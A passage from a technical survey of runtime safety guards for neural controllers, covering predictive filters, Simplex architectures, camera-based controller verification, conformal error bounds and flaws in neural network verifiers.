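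A predictive safety filter computes its safe actions during operation instead of storing them. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, describe a filter that keeps a complete plan for reaching safety at all times. In every control period it does the following:

1. Find a sequence of future actions that satisfies all constraints and ends in a terminal set, an invariant set where a simple controller is known to be safe. Among all such sequences, choose one whose first action is as close as possible to the network's proposal.
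2. Carry out only the first action.
3. Repeat from the new state.

If the model is right, once the filter has found a first plan, one always exists at later steps, because the remaining actions of the old plan still lead to the terminal set, where the simple controller can take over. To allow for model errors, the filter plans with sets of possible states, much as reachability analysis does.

The plan has to be long enough to reach the terminal set. If that set contains only states where the car is no longer closing on the one ahead, a car at 20 m/s needs 4 s (40 control periods) of full braking to reach it. A filter that plans only 20 periods ahead would find no plan, even with a gap of 200 m. A larger terminal set allows shorter plans, but someone has to find that set first.

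Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues used a filter that planned 20 steps ahead, 50 times a second, for a simulated drone. The final tests with the filter on had no constraint violations. For flights with a real drone, they set the bound on model error at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations, rather than the largest measured error of 0.127, because of outliers. They also allowed violations at a penalty when no plan satisfied the constraints. The filter on the real drone therefore did not have the full theoretical guarantee.

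A filter needs less computation if it tests one backup plan instead of searching for the best one. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that simulates the proposed action followed by a learned stopping maneuver, and accepts the action if the robot comes to rest without a violation. On two driving tasks, each repeated five times, this filter allowed no violations during training. Another version, which relied on a neural network's estimate of whether a state was safe instead of simulating the maneuver, allowed some violations.

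### What each method needs

Every one of these methods needs a model of the plant, a safe action to fall back on and enough time to compute the action within a control period. They meet these needs in different ways:

| Method | Model | Source of a safe action | Work in each control period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | Equations of motion and a barrier function | The barrier function, if it takes the limits on the actions into account | A formula or a small quadratic program |
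| Output layer | The same | Constraints that some action can satisfy together | Usually a formula |
| Shield | A finite model that includes every possible transition | A table computed in advance | A table lookup |
| Predictive filter | Equations of motion and a bound on their error | A backup plan that ends in an invariant set | An optimization over many steps, or one simulation |

If a filter misses its deadline, the machine has no checked action to take. One remedy is to continue with the previous backup plan. Errors in the model, such as assuming stronger brakes than the machine has, affect all four methods.

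### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, switches between two complete controllers. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, such as a neural network, that performs well but has no safety proof
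- a simpler backup controller with a proof
- a decision module that chooses which of them controls the plant

The backup controller is proven to keep the plant safe only from a set of states called its recoverable region. The decision module has to switch to the backup before the plant leaves this region. If the car's backup is full braking, the network may coast at 20 m/s only when the gap is above 42 m, the same limit as in the one-step check against the losing set.

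The region also depends on how well the backup controller works. If the backup brakes at only 3 m/s² for comfort, it needs about 67 m to stop from 20 m/s. The decision module would then have to take over about 27 m earlier than with full braking, even though the car is still far from the losing set.

To decide whether an action is safe, the module can simulate the plant for one period if the plant is predictable. If it is not, the module can compute the set of all states the plant could reach in that period. It can also switch whenever the plant comes within a fixed distance of the region's edge, with the distance set large enough that no action could take the plant across the edge in one period. This last method takes the least computation but causes the most unnecessary switches.

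### Neural Simplex

In the traditional architecture, once the backup controller takes over, it stays in control until someone turns the advanced controller back on. The network also learns nothing from its mistake. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2020) added a way to retrain the network during operation and a rule for returning control to it.

When the network outputs an unrecoverable action, one that would take the plant out of the recoverable region, the backup takes over. The network keeps computing actions, but the plant no longer receives them. For each one, a program simulates the next time step and assigns a large penalty if the action is unrecoverable, or a reward based on performance if it isn't. The program adds these samples to the original training data and continues to adjust the weights until the network regains control.

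Phan and colleagues prefer this to imitating the backup controller, which is safe but performs poorly. They found that retraining worked better when it kept the original data and added random variation to the recorded actions. Recording samples while the network was in control also helped, although the network's weights changed only when the backup controller had taken over.

Control returns to the network when another switch is unlikely to follow soon. One rule is to simulate the network and plant for several steps and return control if all the actions are recoverable. A simpler rule is to wait until the plant is well inside the recoverable region. Neither rule affects safety, because the decision module continues to check every action. The safety proof relies on these checks and makes no assumptions about the network's weights, so it still holds after retraining.

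The first test used a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 fixed obstacles. The rover had 32 distance sensors and a top speed of 0.8 m/s, and it could brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needed 0.2 m to stop from top speed. The backup had to take over before the clearance fell below 0.41 m, which is the stopping distance plus a safety distance of 0.2 m and 1 cm to allow for gaps between the sensors. The backup then stopped the rover, turned it to a safe heading and drove on. The network got control back at a clearance of 0.81 m, so at top speed it had about five control periods before another switch could occur.

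The backup took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, and the network received about 71,000 updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the network without the guard from 1,000 random starting positions:

| Updates during operation | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
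| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

Continuing the original training for another 3 million samples helped less than these 71,000 updates, probably because the updates concentrated on situations where the network had just failed. Even so, 8 runs in 1,000 included an unrecoverable action, so the rover still needs the guard. The obstacles were also in the same places in training and testing.

The other main test was an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. Blood glucose should stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L, and low values are especially dangerous. A controller cannot remove insulin after an excessive dose, so the most the backup can do is turn off the pump. The decision module must therefore reject any dose after which glucose could fall below 4 mmol/L even with the pump off.

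The researchers deliberately undertrained the first network. The backup took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the next 9,600. In a test without the guard, the original network produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained network produced none. This is a large improvement, but the original controller was very poor and the patient was a linear model, so the results are weaker evidence about well-trained networks or real patients.

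### Guards on a fighter jet

The X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16, has flown with both older and newer safeguards. Edwards Air Force Base reports that teams flew the jet with machine-learning controllers, including in simulated dogfights that brought it within 2,000 feet of a crewed F-16. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the AI flew within a system of "safety trips" from the late 1990s that monitors more than 200 limits. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* reports that an AI controller flew 27 intercepts of another aircraft in eight flights in April 2026. A parallel program tested safety rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their operators.

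Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give more detail about a guard based on barrier functions. They tested it on the same jet in September 2024, with a human pilot in place of a network. The guard repeatedly simulates a backup maneuver, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, and finds the smallest safety margin h along the way. It then mixes the two commands:

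action = (1 − λ) · pilot's command + λ · backup command, with λ = e^{−βh} for h ≥ 0.

λ rises from near zero far from any limit, where the pilot has almost full control, to 1 at h = 0, where the backup has full control. If the braking car used this rule with β = 0.05, then at h = 20 a proposal to hold speed would become a deceleration of 0.37 · 5 ≈ 1.8 m/s². The transition is smooth, and the guard does not have to solve an optimization problem.

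The guard completed all 14 test points in five flights, although the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits. In one test, it kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb above the ceiling and then descend below the floor. In another, the pilot pulled much harder than the 4 g limit allowed. The guard's commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g because the aircraft responds with a delay. The simplified design equations do not predict this overshoot, so a guard on a real aircraft needs stricter limits than the ones it has to enforce.

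A filter can treat a network's commands the same way as a pilot's, so the results are relevant to learned controllers. But 14 tests are too few to estimate a small failure rate, and a network may push against a limit in ways a test pilot would not.

### When a guard intervenes too much

A guard can keep a machine safe but prevent it from doing its job. A weak backup controller, a small α, large cells or a short planning horizon can all cause unnecessary interventions. Improving the guard is the most direct remedy, but it may require a better model or more computation.

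Another problem is chattering, which occurs when a network repeatedly proposes an action that the guard rejects. The car might brake, drop back, accelerate and then brake again, which wears out the machine and makes its motion jerky. In a Simplex system, a wide gap between the switching and return boundaries reduces chattering, as in the rover test. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues reduced it in their predictive filter by considering two of the network's future actions instead of one.

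Training with the filter in place can reduce chattering further. The researchers also subtracted from the reward a penalty that grew with the square of the filter's correction, and they started each run from a state where the filter could find a safe plan. With a moderate penalty, the simulated drone's inputs changed less than half as fast as after ordinary training. On a real drone with the filter on, the average return rose from 264 to 316, out of a maximum of 375. Ordinary training with a penalty for violations reached 312, so most of this gain in return did not require training with the filter. But it broke the constraints in 14 percent of training steps, compared with 6 percent when training with the filter.

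In theory, training with a filter need not reduce final performance. Oh and colleagues prove this for a perfect filter, which rejects an action only if it could take the system into the losing set. Such a filter never changes the actions of a safe controller, so the best safe controller earns the same reward with or without it. Any controller combined with the filter is also safe, so the highest reward possible with the filter is the highest that any safe controller can earn.

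The theorem assumes that training starts outside the losing set, the plant does not change over time, and the learning algorithm finds the best controller. Real filters also reject some safe actions. For example, the braking filter with α = 0.5 forbids coasting at 60 m, although the car could coast safely until 42 m. A controller trained with that filter might never learn to follow as closely as is safe.

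Several recent methods nevertheless leave safety entirely to the filter. The controllers in *FAITH* (2026) and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) train with a filter but have no safety term in their reward. They can still learn to take the filter into account, because it changes what happens after each action.

### Networks that depend on the guard

A network trained with a guard may never learn to avoid danger on its own. Yang and colleagues tested this in a simulation where a robot had to reach a goal among obstacles. They trained networks with a barrier filter, with a penalty for actions the filter would reject, with both, and with neither. The table gives the share of 1,000 test runs that reached the goal.

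| Training | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

When run without the filter, the network trained only with it did worse than one with no safety training. The penalty prevented most of this dependence on the filter. Adding the filter to the penalty made little difference to the final success rate, but it helped prevent collisions during training.

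Phan and colleagues found an even stronger effect on a pendulum. When training replaced each unrecoverable action with a safe one and the network learned only from the replacement, it got no feedback on its own mistakes and later produced an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. The network produced none in testing when training instead penalized its own action and ended the run safely.

Training with a guard can make a controller depend on it, but the size of this effect varies. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 controllers with different guards and settings. In a two-dimensional spacecraft-docking task, one group of controllers trained with a guard succeeded in 92 percent of tests with it and 34 percent without it. In a pendulum task, the same kind of training caused no dependence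 on the guard. The results also varied with the random numbers used in training.

When a controller would later run without a guard, Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training it without one and penalizing violations. When training itself had to be safe, a Simplex guard with a penalty for interventions worked best. They think it outperformed barrier filters because it intervened later, which let the network experience a wider range of states.

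If the guard will stay in place, training with it makes more sense, because the network then learns to control the system it will be part of. A penalty for corrections is still useful in case the guard fails. In Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' simulations, a drone trained with a moderate penalty had an average return of 214 with the guard and only 31 without it. With a penalty ten times as large, the return was 211 in both cases, but the drone still violated some constraints without the guard.

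Yang and colleagues ran a humanoid robot without the filter because noisy position estimates make a filter hard to use during operation. The robot avoided obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed stairs with steps 0.3 m high. These tests show that a network can learn much of what a filter does, but safety is not guaranteed without the filter. In the simpler simulation, the best network failed in about one run in 14 when the filter was removed.

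## Controllers that steer by camera

The proofs and guards described so far assume that the controller receives the state as a short list of numbers, such as a gap and a closing speed. Many vehicles have to get this information from a camera. A neural network may estimate the state from the picture and pass it to a simple controller, or it may turn the picture directly into an action, which is called end-to-end control.

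A closed-loop proof requires the set of images the camera could take in each state, and nobody can write that set down. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of requiring a network to recognize every image of a car 5 m ahead. Those images depend on the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, so the requirement has no exact input range.

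Verifiers can prove that a controller's output stays the same when each pixel in a photograph changes slightly, which covers sensor noise. The images within those limits form a "box" around the photograph. This method does not work well for fog, shadows and worn paint, which change many pixels by large amounts. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and a runway line at 0.6 crosses asphalt at 0.4. To include a shadow that darkens part of the scene by 0.2, the box must allow every pixel to change by up to 0.2. But a change of only 0.1 can turn both line and asphalt the same gray, so the box also contains images with no line at all, on which no controller can steer correctly.

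### A generator in place of the camera

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a neural network that draws the pictures. Their test case is a Cessna 208B that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s with a camera on its right wing. Its state consists of the distance p from the centerline, in metres, and the heading error θ, in degrees. A program shrinks each camera image to 8 × 16 gray pixels. The controller's network estimates p and θ from these 128 numbers, and a formula sets the steering angle:

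φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

If the aircraft is 5 m to one side and parallel to the centerline, it steers back by 3.7 degrees. Over a time step Δt, the state changes as follows, where v is the speed and L = 5 m is the distance between the front and back wheels:

p ← p + vΔt · sin θ, θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt · tan φ.

To imitate the camera, the researchers trained a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN) on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all showing the same 200 m stretch of one runway. One part of the GAN, the generator, produces an image for a given state. The other part learns to distinguish generated images from the simulator's, which pushes the generator to make more realistic ones. The generator also takes two latent variables, extra inputs that account for differences between images taken in the same state. These mainly represent the position along the runway, which determines whether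 a dash of the centerline is in view.

The researchers then trained a simpler ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, to copy the generator, and connected its output to the controller's input. The combined network has four inputs (p, θ and the two latent variables) instead of 128 pixels, so existing closed-loop methods can analyze it.

The states were divided into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all values of the latent variables. These bounds and the equations of motion then gave every cell that the aircraft could enter next.

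The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway, which extends 10 m to either side of the centerline, if its initial heading error is reasonably small. It was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outward, which probably have too little room to turn. The researchers also proved that an aircraft that starts within 10 m of the centerline, pointed within 10 degrees of its direction, reaches a small region near the center within 16 s and stays there.

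Both proofs cover only pictures that the generator can produce. To check how well these match the training pictures, Katz and colleagues used a verifier to find the closest generated picture to each one. They compared two generators, and one apparently produced only pictures of the gaps between centerline dashes. A proof based on that generator would not have covered the controller's behavior when a dash was in view. Katz and colleagues used the better generator, but a good match to the training pictures is no evidence about other runways, weather or times of day.

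The limits on the latent variables also affect what the proof covers. The generator drew faulty pictures near the ends of their range, so the researchers narrowed the range from ±1 to ±0.8. This removed unrealistic pictures that could have made the proof fail, but the proof also no longer covers any realistic pictures from the excluded part of the range.

### Emergency braking

Cai and colleagues repeated the taxiing analysis with a method that preserves the link between state and action and covers two control periods at once. The final region shrank from 661 cells to 240. They then analyzed a car that must brake for a stopped vehicle, starting up to 60 m away at speeds up to 30 m/s. For a controller that acts 20 times a second, their method left more than a third of the cells undecided.

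The main cause was rounding to whole cells. Each cell is 0.6 m long, and a slow car covers only a small part of that in 0.05 s, but the analysis must count the next cell as reachable. After enough steps, the computed set reaches the obstacle. With 10 control steps a second, the undecided share fell to 7.4 percent, although the car braked slightly worse.

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled every cell of the grayscale problem at the original rate and most cells of a color version:

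| Pictures | Analysis | Proved safe | Crash found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grayscale | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Grayscale | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| Color | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

More than half of the grayscale proofs came from working backward from the crash states. The whole analysis took 1,043 hours of GPU time, nearly all of it on cells that the earlier method had left undecided. Many of the crashes were unavoidable. Full braking slows this car at about 7.9 m/s², which is too little to prevent a crash from roughly 32 percent of the starting states (the losing set).

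For the color version, Akinwande and colleagues built a generator whose latent variables are physical quantities, such as lighting, so a range of latent values corresponds to a known range of conditions. A GAN's latent variables have no clear physical meaning. The new generator has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million for the earlier GAN, and reproduced unseen simulator images more accurately. Almost all the undecided cells are ones the program had not yet analyzed.

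In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed the latent variables from the image generator and trained it to produce images that lead the controller to the same action as the original camera images. They studied end-to-end controllers with about 37,000 parameters, including one that turns a 96 × 96 image into a braking command. The computed safety margins were 1.9 to 69 times more precise than with a GAN. However, the generator produces only one image per state, so the proof doesn't cover variation in lighting or appearance. In the braking task, simulated runs with generated images also differed from runs with camera images by an average of 4.5 percent of the state range, so a proof with a narrow margin might not hold for camera images.

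### Pictures from geometry

If a camera faces a flat object of known shape, engineers can calculate the image instead of training a neural network to generate it. A pinhole camera with focal length f projects a point at sideways distance x and depth z to the position fx/z on its sensor. With an 8 mm lens and pixels 0.015 mm wide, a 0.41 m sign at a distance of 1 m appears about 217 pixels wide.

Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, used such calculations to train networks that estimate the camera's position from a black-and-white image. They tested each network on a grid of positions and extended the result to the positions in between with the bound

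error ≤ η(L₁L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here ε is the largest error on the grid and η is the grid spacing. L₁ limits how fast the picture changes with position, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the picture. For a road sign, the bound was 50 · (1 · 0.165 + 1) + 375 ≈ 434 mm.

The network's median error was 57 mm. Four standard geometric methods had medians of 4 to 11 mm, but they returned no usable estimate for 14 to 30 percent of the pictures, and some of their estimates were wrong by more than 60 degrees. The network always returned an estimate within the certified bound. But for a small model of runway markings, that bound was about 2 m at distances of 1.2 to 4 m, which is probably too loose for steering. The guarantee also requires a calibrated camera, a target fully in view and limited interference from the background, conditions rarely met on an ordinary street.

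### Allowing for perception errors

Once the error has a bound, the controller or its guard can allow for it. If the camera may overestimate the gap by up to 2 m, a guard for the car with 5 m/s² brakes has to subtract 2 m from every reading. At 20 m/s, it can then allow coasting only when the measured gap is above 44 m, instead of 42 m. Reachability analysis can include the error as one more uncertain number, so the verifier doesn't have to model images.

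In most scenes nobody can prove such a bound, but engineers can estimate one from test drives. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns measured errors into a bound with a chosen probability of holding. Suppose there are N measured errors and the next one may exceed the bound with probability α at most. The method sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

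k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

For example, an engineer records the largest error in each of 19 drives and wants a 90 percent bound. Then k = 20 · 0.9 = 18, so the bound is the 18th smallest of these errors. If that is 1.6 m, the largest error in the next drive has at least a 90 percent probability of being at most 1.6 m. This is because the new drive is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and in 18 of them its error is within the bound. The probability is an average over possible sets of test drives as well as over the new drive. A 99 percent bound would need at least 99 drives.

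The argument requires the old and new drives to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probabilities do not depend on their order. Successive images within one drive are usually not exchangeable, because each depends on what happened before, so the example uses one number per drive. An engineer could instead calculate a separate bound for each time step and divide α among the steps. With 90 steps and a total α of 5 percent, each step would get 0.056 percent, which requires at least 1,799 drives.

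Changing the controller also breaks exchangeability. Suppose the car kept a gap of at least 60 m in the test drives, and engineers then use the 1.6 m bound to justify following more closely. The camera now takes pictures unlike any from the test drives, so the bound may no longer hold. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) therefore adds a margin each time the controller changes. Other road users can cause the same problem. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) gives the example of pedestrians who behave differently when the car drives differently.

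Engineers could in principle give more weight to the old drives that resemble the new conditions, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) explains that the probabilities this requires are hard to estimate for high-dimensional data such as images. A simpler remedy is to finalize the controller first and then test it on complete runs, as in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025).

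*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) combines conformal bounds with reachability analysis. In the main camera test, a simulated car with a weak engine rocks back and forth in a valley until it can climb out. A network estimates the car's position from blurred 400 × 600 images. The errors depended strongly on that position, so the researchers divided the valley into up to seven regions, each with its own bound.

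With seven regions, the computed sets had a total width of 4.36 over 90 steps, compared with 5.51 for the best method whose bounds depended only on time, but the calculation took 256 hours instead of 48. In 2,000 new runs, the errors stayed within the bounds 95.2 percent of the time, close to the 95 percent target. The calibration runs had the same kind of blur as the test runs, so the result does not extend to worse blur.

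### Large driving and robot models

Conformal prediction treats the perception network as a black box, so the network's size doesn't matter. Closed-loop proofs through the images are much more limited. In the color braking problem, Akinwande and colleagues used 10 hours of graphics-processor time to prove 120 of the 10,000 cells safe with a perception network of 98,000 parameters. In the same time, they proved only 10 cells safe with a network of 1.73 million parameters that uses attention, the mechanism behind transformers. The larger network was more than twice as accurate at estimating distance, though.

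Vision-language-action models turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. OpenVLA, an open model released in 2024, has about 7 billion parameters, roughly 4,000 times as many as the larger braking network and 50 times as many as VGG-16. α,β-CROWN verified only single passes through VGG-16.

Safety work on these models therefore relies on training and on checks during operation. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes SafeVLA, a training method that limits hazardous behavior on average, which can still allow rare disasters. *Pre-VLA* (2026) checks short sequences of actions before the robot executes them and has the model generate new ones if they fail. The check uses a neural network, so it can also make mistakes.

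A barrier filter could guard even a model of this size, but to prevent a collision it needs measurements of the gap and the closing speed. If these come from the model's own camera, the filter also needs a bound on the perception error. Radar measures both quantities directly, and its errors are probably easier to bound than those of a network that processes camera images.

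## Where a proof does not cover the deployed system

A safety proof applies to a model of the controlled machine, and the real machine can differ from that model in its brakes, timing, arithmetic or surroundings. Most of these differences leave the proof valid for the model, but the engineer needs another proof for the real machine. Only a comparison with the real machine can reveal this problem. An error in the verifier is worse because it can invalidate the proof, so the safety claim may be false even for the model. Checking the mathematics can show that a proof is invalid.

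### The plant model

The barrier function h = p − v²/10 assumes that the car can brake at 5 m/s². At a gap of p = 45 m and a closing speed of v = 20 m/s, h = 45 − 40 = 5, so the state is safe according to the certificate. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 20²/(2·4) = 50 m to stop. Even with full braking, it hits the vehicle ahead at a closing speed of √(20² − 2·4·45) = √40 ≈ 6.3 m/s.

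The simplest remedy is to prove safety for the weakest braking that engineers expect. With h = p − v²/8, full braking at 4 m/s² keeps h constant and stronger braking raises it, so one certificate covers both roads, though not ice, where braking would be weaker than 4 m/s². In dry weather, the car then has to keep an extra 10 m of distance at 20 m/s and an extra 22.5 m at 30 m/s.

A monitor could also compare the car's motion with the model. Under full braking at 5 m/s², the original h stays constant. On the wet road it falls from 5 to 1.4 in the first second, and a monitor could detect this drop within a few control periods. The warning comes too late here because the car was already in the losing set when it started to brake. Gentle braking earlier in the trip would not have revealed the problem either, since a wet road limits only hard braking.

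Verifiers can include an uncertain quantity in the equations of motion, but the proof then depends on what the verifier assumes about how that quantity varies. One car model in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues describe has a small unknown error in its acceleration. JuliaReach treats this error as constant during each run. Its proof therefore covers a steady disturbance, such as a uniform slope, but not one that changes during the run, such as gusts of wind.

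Researchers sometimes simplify the plant to make a proof possible. Ladner and colleagues describe a stability benchmark that replaces a quadrotor's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. This removes the sines and cosines, which many verifiers cannot handle. Two tools settled all 80 instances, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. To apply the proofs to a real quadrotor, an engineer would have to bound how far the network differs from the equations and how far the equations differ from the aircraft's actual motion.

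### Control timing

In the competition's single-pendulum problem, a network sets the torque on an inverted pendulum every 0.05 s. The pendulum starts between 1.0 and 1.175 radians from upright, and its angle must stay between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 s to 1 s. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach held the torque constant between readings, as a digital controller does, and proved the pendulum meets this requirement. The fourth tool, immrax, modeled the torque as changing continuously with the angle. In that model, a pendulum that starts at the largest permitted angle and speed does not get below 1 radian by 0.5 s.

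The car that should follow at 40 m shows how a controller can do better with less frequent readings. Its controller changes the gap at a rate of u = −0.5e, where e is the distance error. If the controller holds u for one second at a time, an error of 4 m shrinks to 1 m in two seconds. With continuous feedback, it shrinks only to 4·exp(−0.5·2) ≈ 1.5 m. The held action corrects more strongly because it is based on an older, larger error. Something similar probably explains the pendulum result.

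Holding an action for too long has the opposite effect. If the same controller holds each action for 5 s, an error of 4 m becomes −6 m and then 9 m. An engineer therefore cannot assume that either version is the cautious one.

The remedy is to verify the loop with the timing it will have in use. If the computer sometimes responds late, the verifier can treat the delay as an uncertain number with a known range. The proofs from immrax, including one for cruise control that took 0.12 s, do not cover a digital controller. Sasaki and colleagues also name a spacecraft-like attitude-control problem as one where the assumption changed the outcome, but their report is inconsistent, since its table lists a violation and its text describes a proof.

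### Arithmetic

Most verifiers prove statements about a network that calculates with unlimited precision. A deployed network nearly always uses floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of binary digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0. Adding the same terms in a different order, as 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1, gives 1. Each neuron adds up many products in an order that depends on the processor and the software, and on parallel hardware the order can change between runs.

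For a controller with a continuous output, rounding errors usually have a tiny effect. If rounding changes a deceleration of 5 m/s² by a millionth of a m/s², the 40 m stopping distance changes by less than a hundredth of a millimetre. The ACAS Xu networks are more sensitive because the system issues the advisory with the lowest score. If strong left and strong right have almost equal scores, a rounding error can switch the advisory from one to the other.

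Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, demonstrated the problem on image classifiers, which also choose between scores. They took images for which the verifier MIPVerify had proved that small changes would not alter the classification. They adjusted the brightness of each image until the proof only just succeeded, then looked for a permitted change that made the running network classify the image differently. They tested 64 images with five ways of computing the same network, and found such a change in 82 of the 320 cases. The fastest and least precise of the five failed for 32 images, and the most reliable failed for 8.

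These images were deliberately adjusted to be close to the limit of what the verifier could prove, so the failure rate does not apply to ordinary images. A verifier that over-approximates is partly protected because it tends to reject such borderline cases. CROWN, a predecessor of α,β-CROWN, proved the property for 29 of 32 original images in one dataset and for none of the adjusted ones. But when Jia and Rinard could choose the network's weights, they got CROWN to produce false proofs too.

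An engineer might allow for rounding error by requiring a margin, for example that the best score beats the others by at least 0.001. This works only if someone has proved that the deployed program's rounding error is smaller than the margin. Jia and Rinard discuss verifiers that round every bound in the safe direction, but the result still depends on how the deployed program calculates. They therefore want developers to specify which implementations a proof covers.

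They also suggest restricting the network to numbers with few digits. Suppose the exact result of a calculation is always a multiple of 0.01 and the computer's error is always below 0.004. If the computer gets 0.5237, the exact result must be 0.52, so rounding to the nearest hundredth removes the error. The verifier and the deployed network then get the same result.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a deployed network can behave very differently from the verified one. They modified a digit classifier so that its behavior depended on the precision or order of its calculations. One version classified 98.11 percent of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another classified 0.11 percent correctly when a graphics processor handled the images one at a time, and 98.11 percent when the same processor handled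 them in batches of ten.

The researchers then tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All eight missed the behavior that depended on precision and the hardest version of the behavior that depended on order. They all detected the easiest version, and four detected a version of intermediate difficulty. Szász and colleagues attribute those four detections to luck, since none of the methods guarantees them. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce such behavior by accident, so these results matter most when someone may have tampered with the network.

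Using exact arithmetic in the verifier would not help, because the deployed network would still round its results. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic bounds the deployed output if it uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations as the deployed network. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result. They suspect that this problem is NP-hard and do not offer a verifier that solves it. It is therefore much easier to run the controller on hardware and software that always calculate in the same order.

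### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a complicated program and can contain bugs. In the 2023 verification competition, Marabou reported a proof for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. Nobody could refute them during the competition because no other tool had found a counterexample.

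The same uncertainty applies to ACT's 200 proofs on this benchmark in 2026. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all instances with easily found counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to expose.

Zhou and colleagues therefore built problems with known answers. They trained 26 networks to make mistakes at chosen inputs and to resist the usual search methods elsewhere, which left 206 hidden counterexamples. They mixed in ordinary instances so developers could not assume every property was false. A verifier that reports a proof for a property with a hidden counterexample must have a bug. The test exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

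The competition now uses a version of this test. In 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, every instance had a counterexample, so any reported proof indicated a bug. In 2026, five tools each proved 14 of the 60 instances. α,β-CROWN also found 45 counterexamples and gave its only incorrect result of the main competition. Its developers had proposed the benchmark.

Another test, SAT ReLU, converts 100 random logic puzzles into networks in much the same way as the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the puzzles have a solution, and the designer knows which ones. Four tools answered all 100 correctly.

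Across the main benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues counted 1,135 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | Mostly on a text-classification benchmark |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on text classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on text classification |
| SuperSimple | 14 | All on SAT ReLU |
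| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted images, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Both on generated images |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The total gives little indication of how often verifiers report false proofs. Agate's developer found a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid, and the counts for the other tools do not separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples. The distinction matters because a false proof can lead an engineer to put an unsafe controller on the road, while a faulty counterexample may lead to unnecessary repairs.

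The competition's 150-point penalty for an incorrect result cancels the points from 15 correct ones. On the text-classification benchmark, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for 963 correct answers and lost 12,900 for 86 errors, so it scored zero. However, the penalty applies only to detected errors. SobolBox samples a network's outputs and reports a property as proved if the sampled range contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox reported 204 such proofs and received only two penalties.

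Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share code. α,β-CROWN, SuperSimple and the closed-loop tool CROWN-Reach all use the auto_LiRPA library to compute bounds, so a bug in it could affect all three.

### Checking counterexamples

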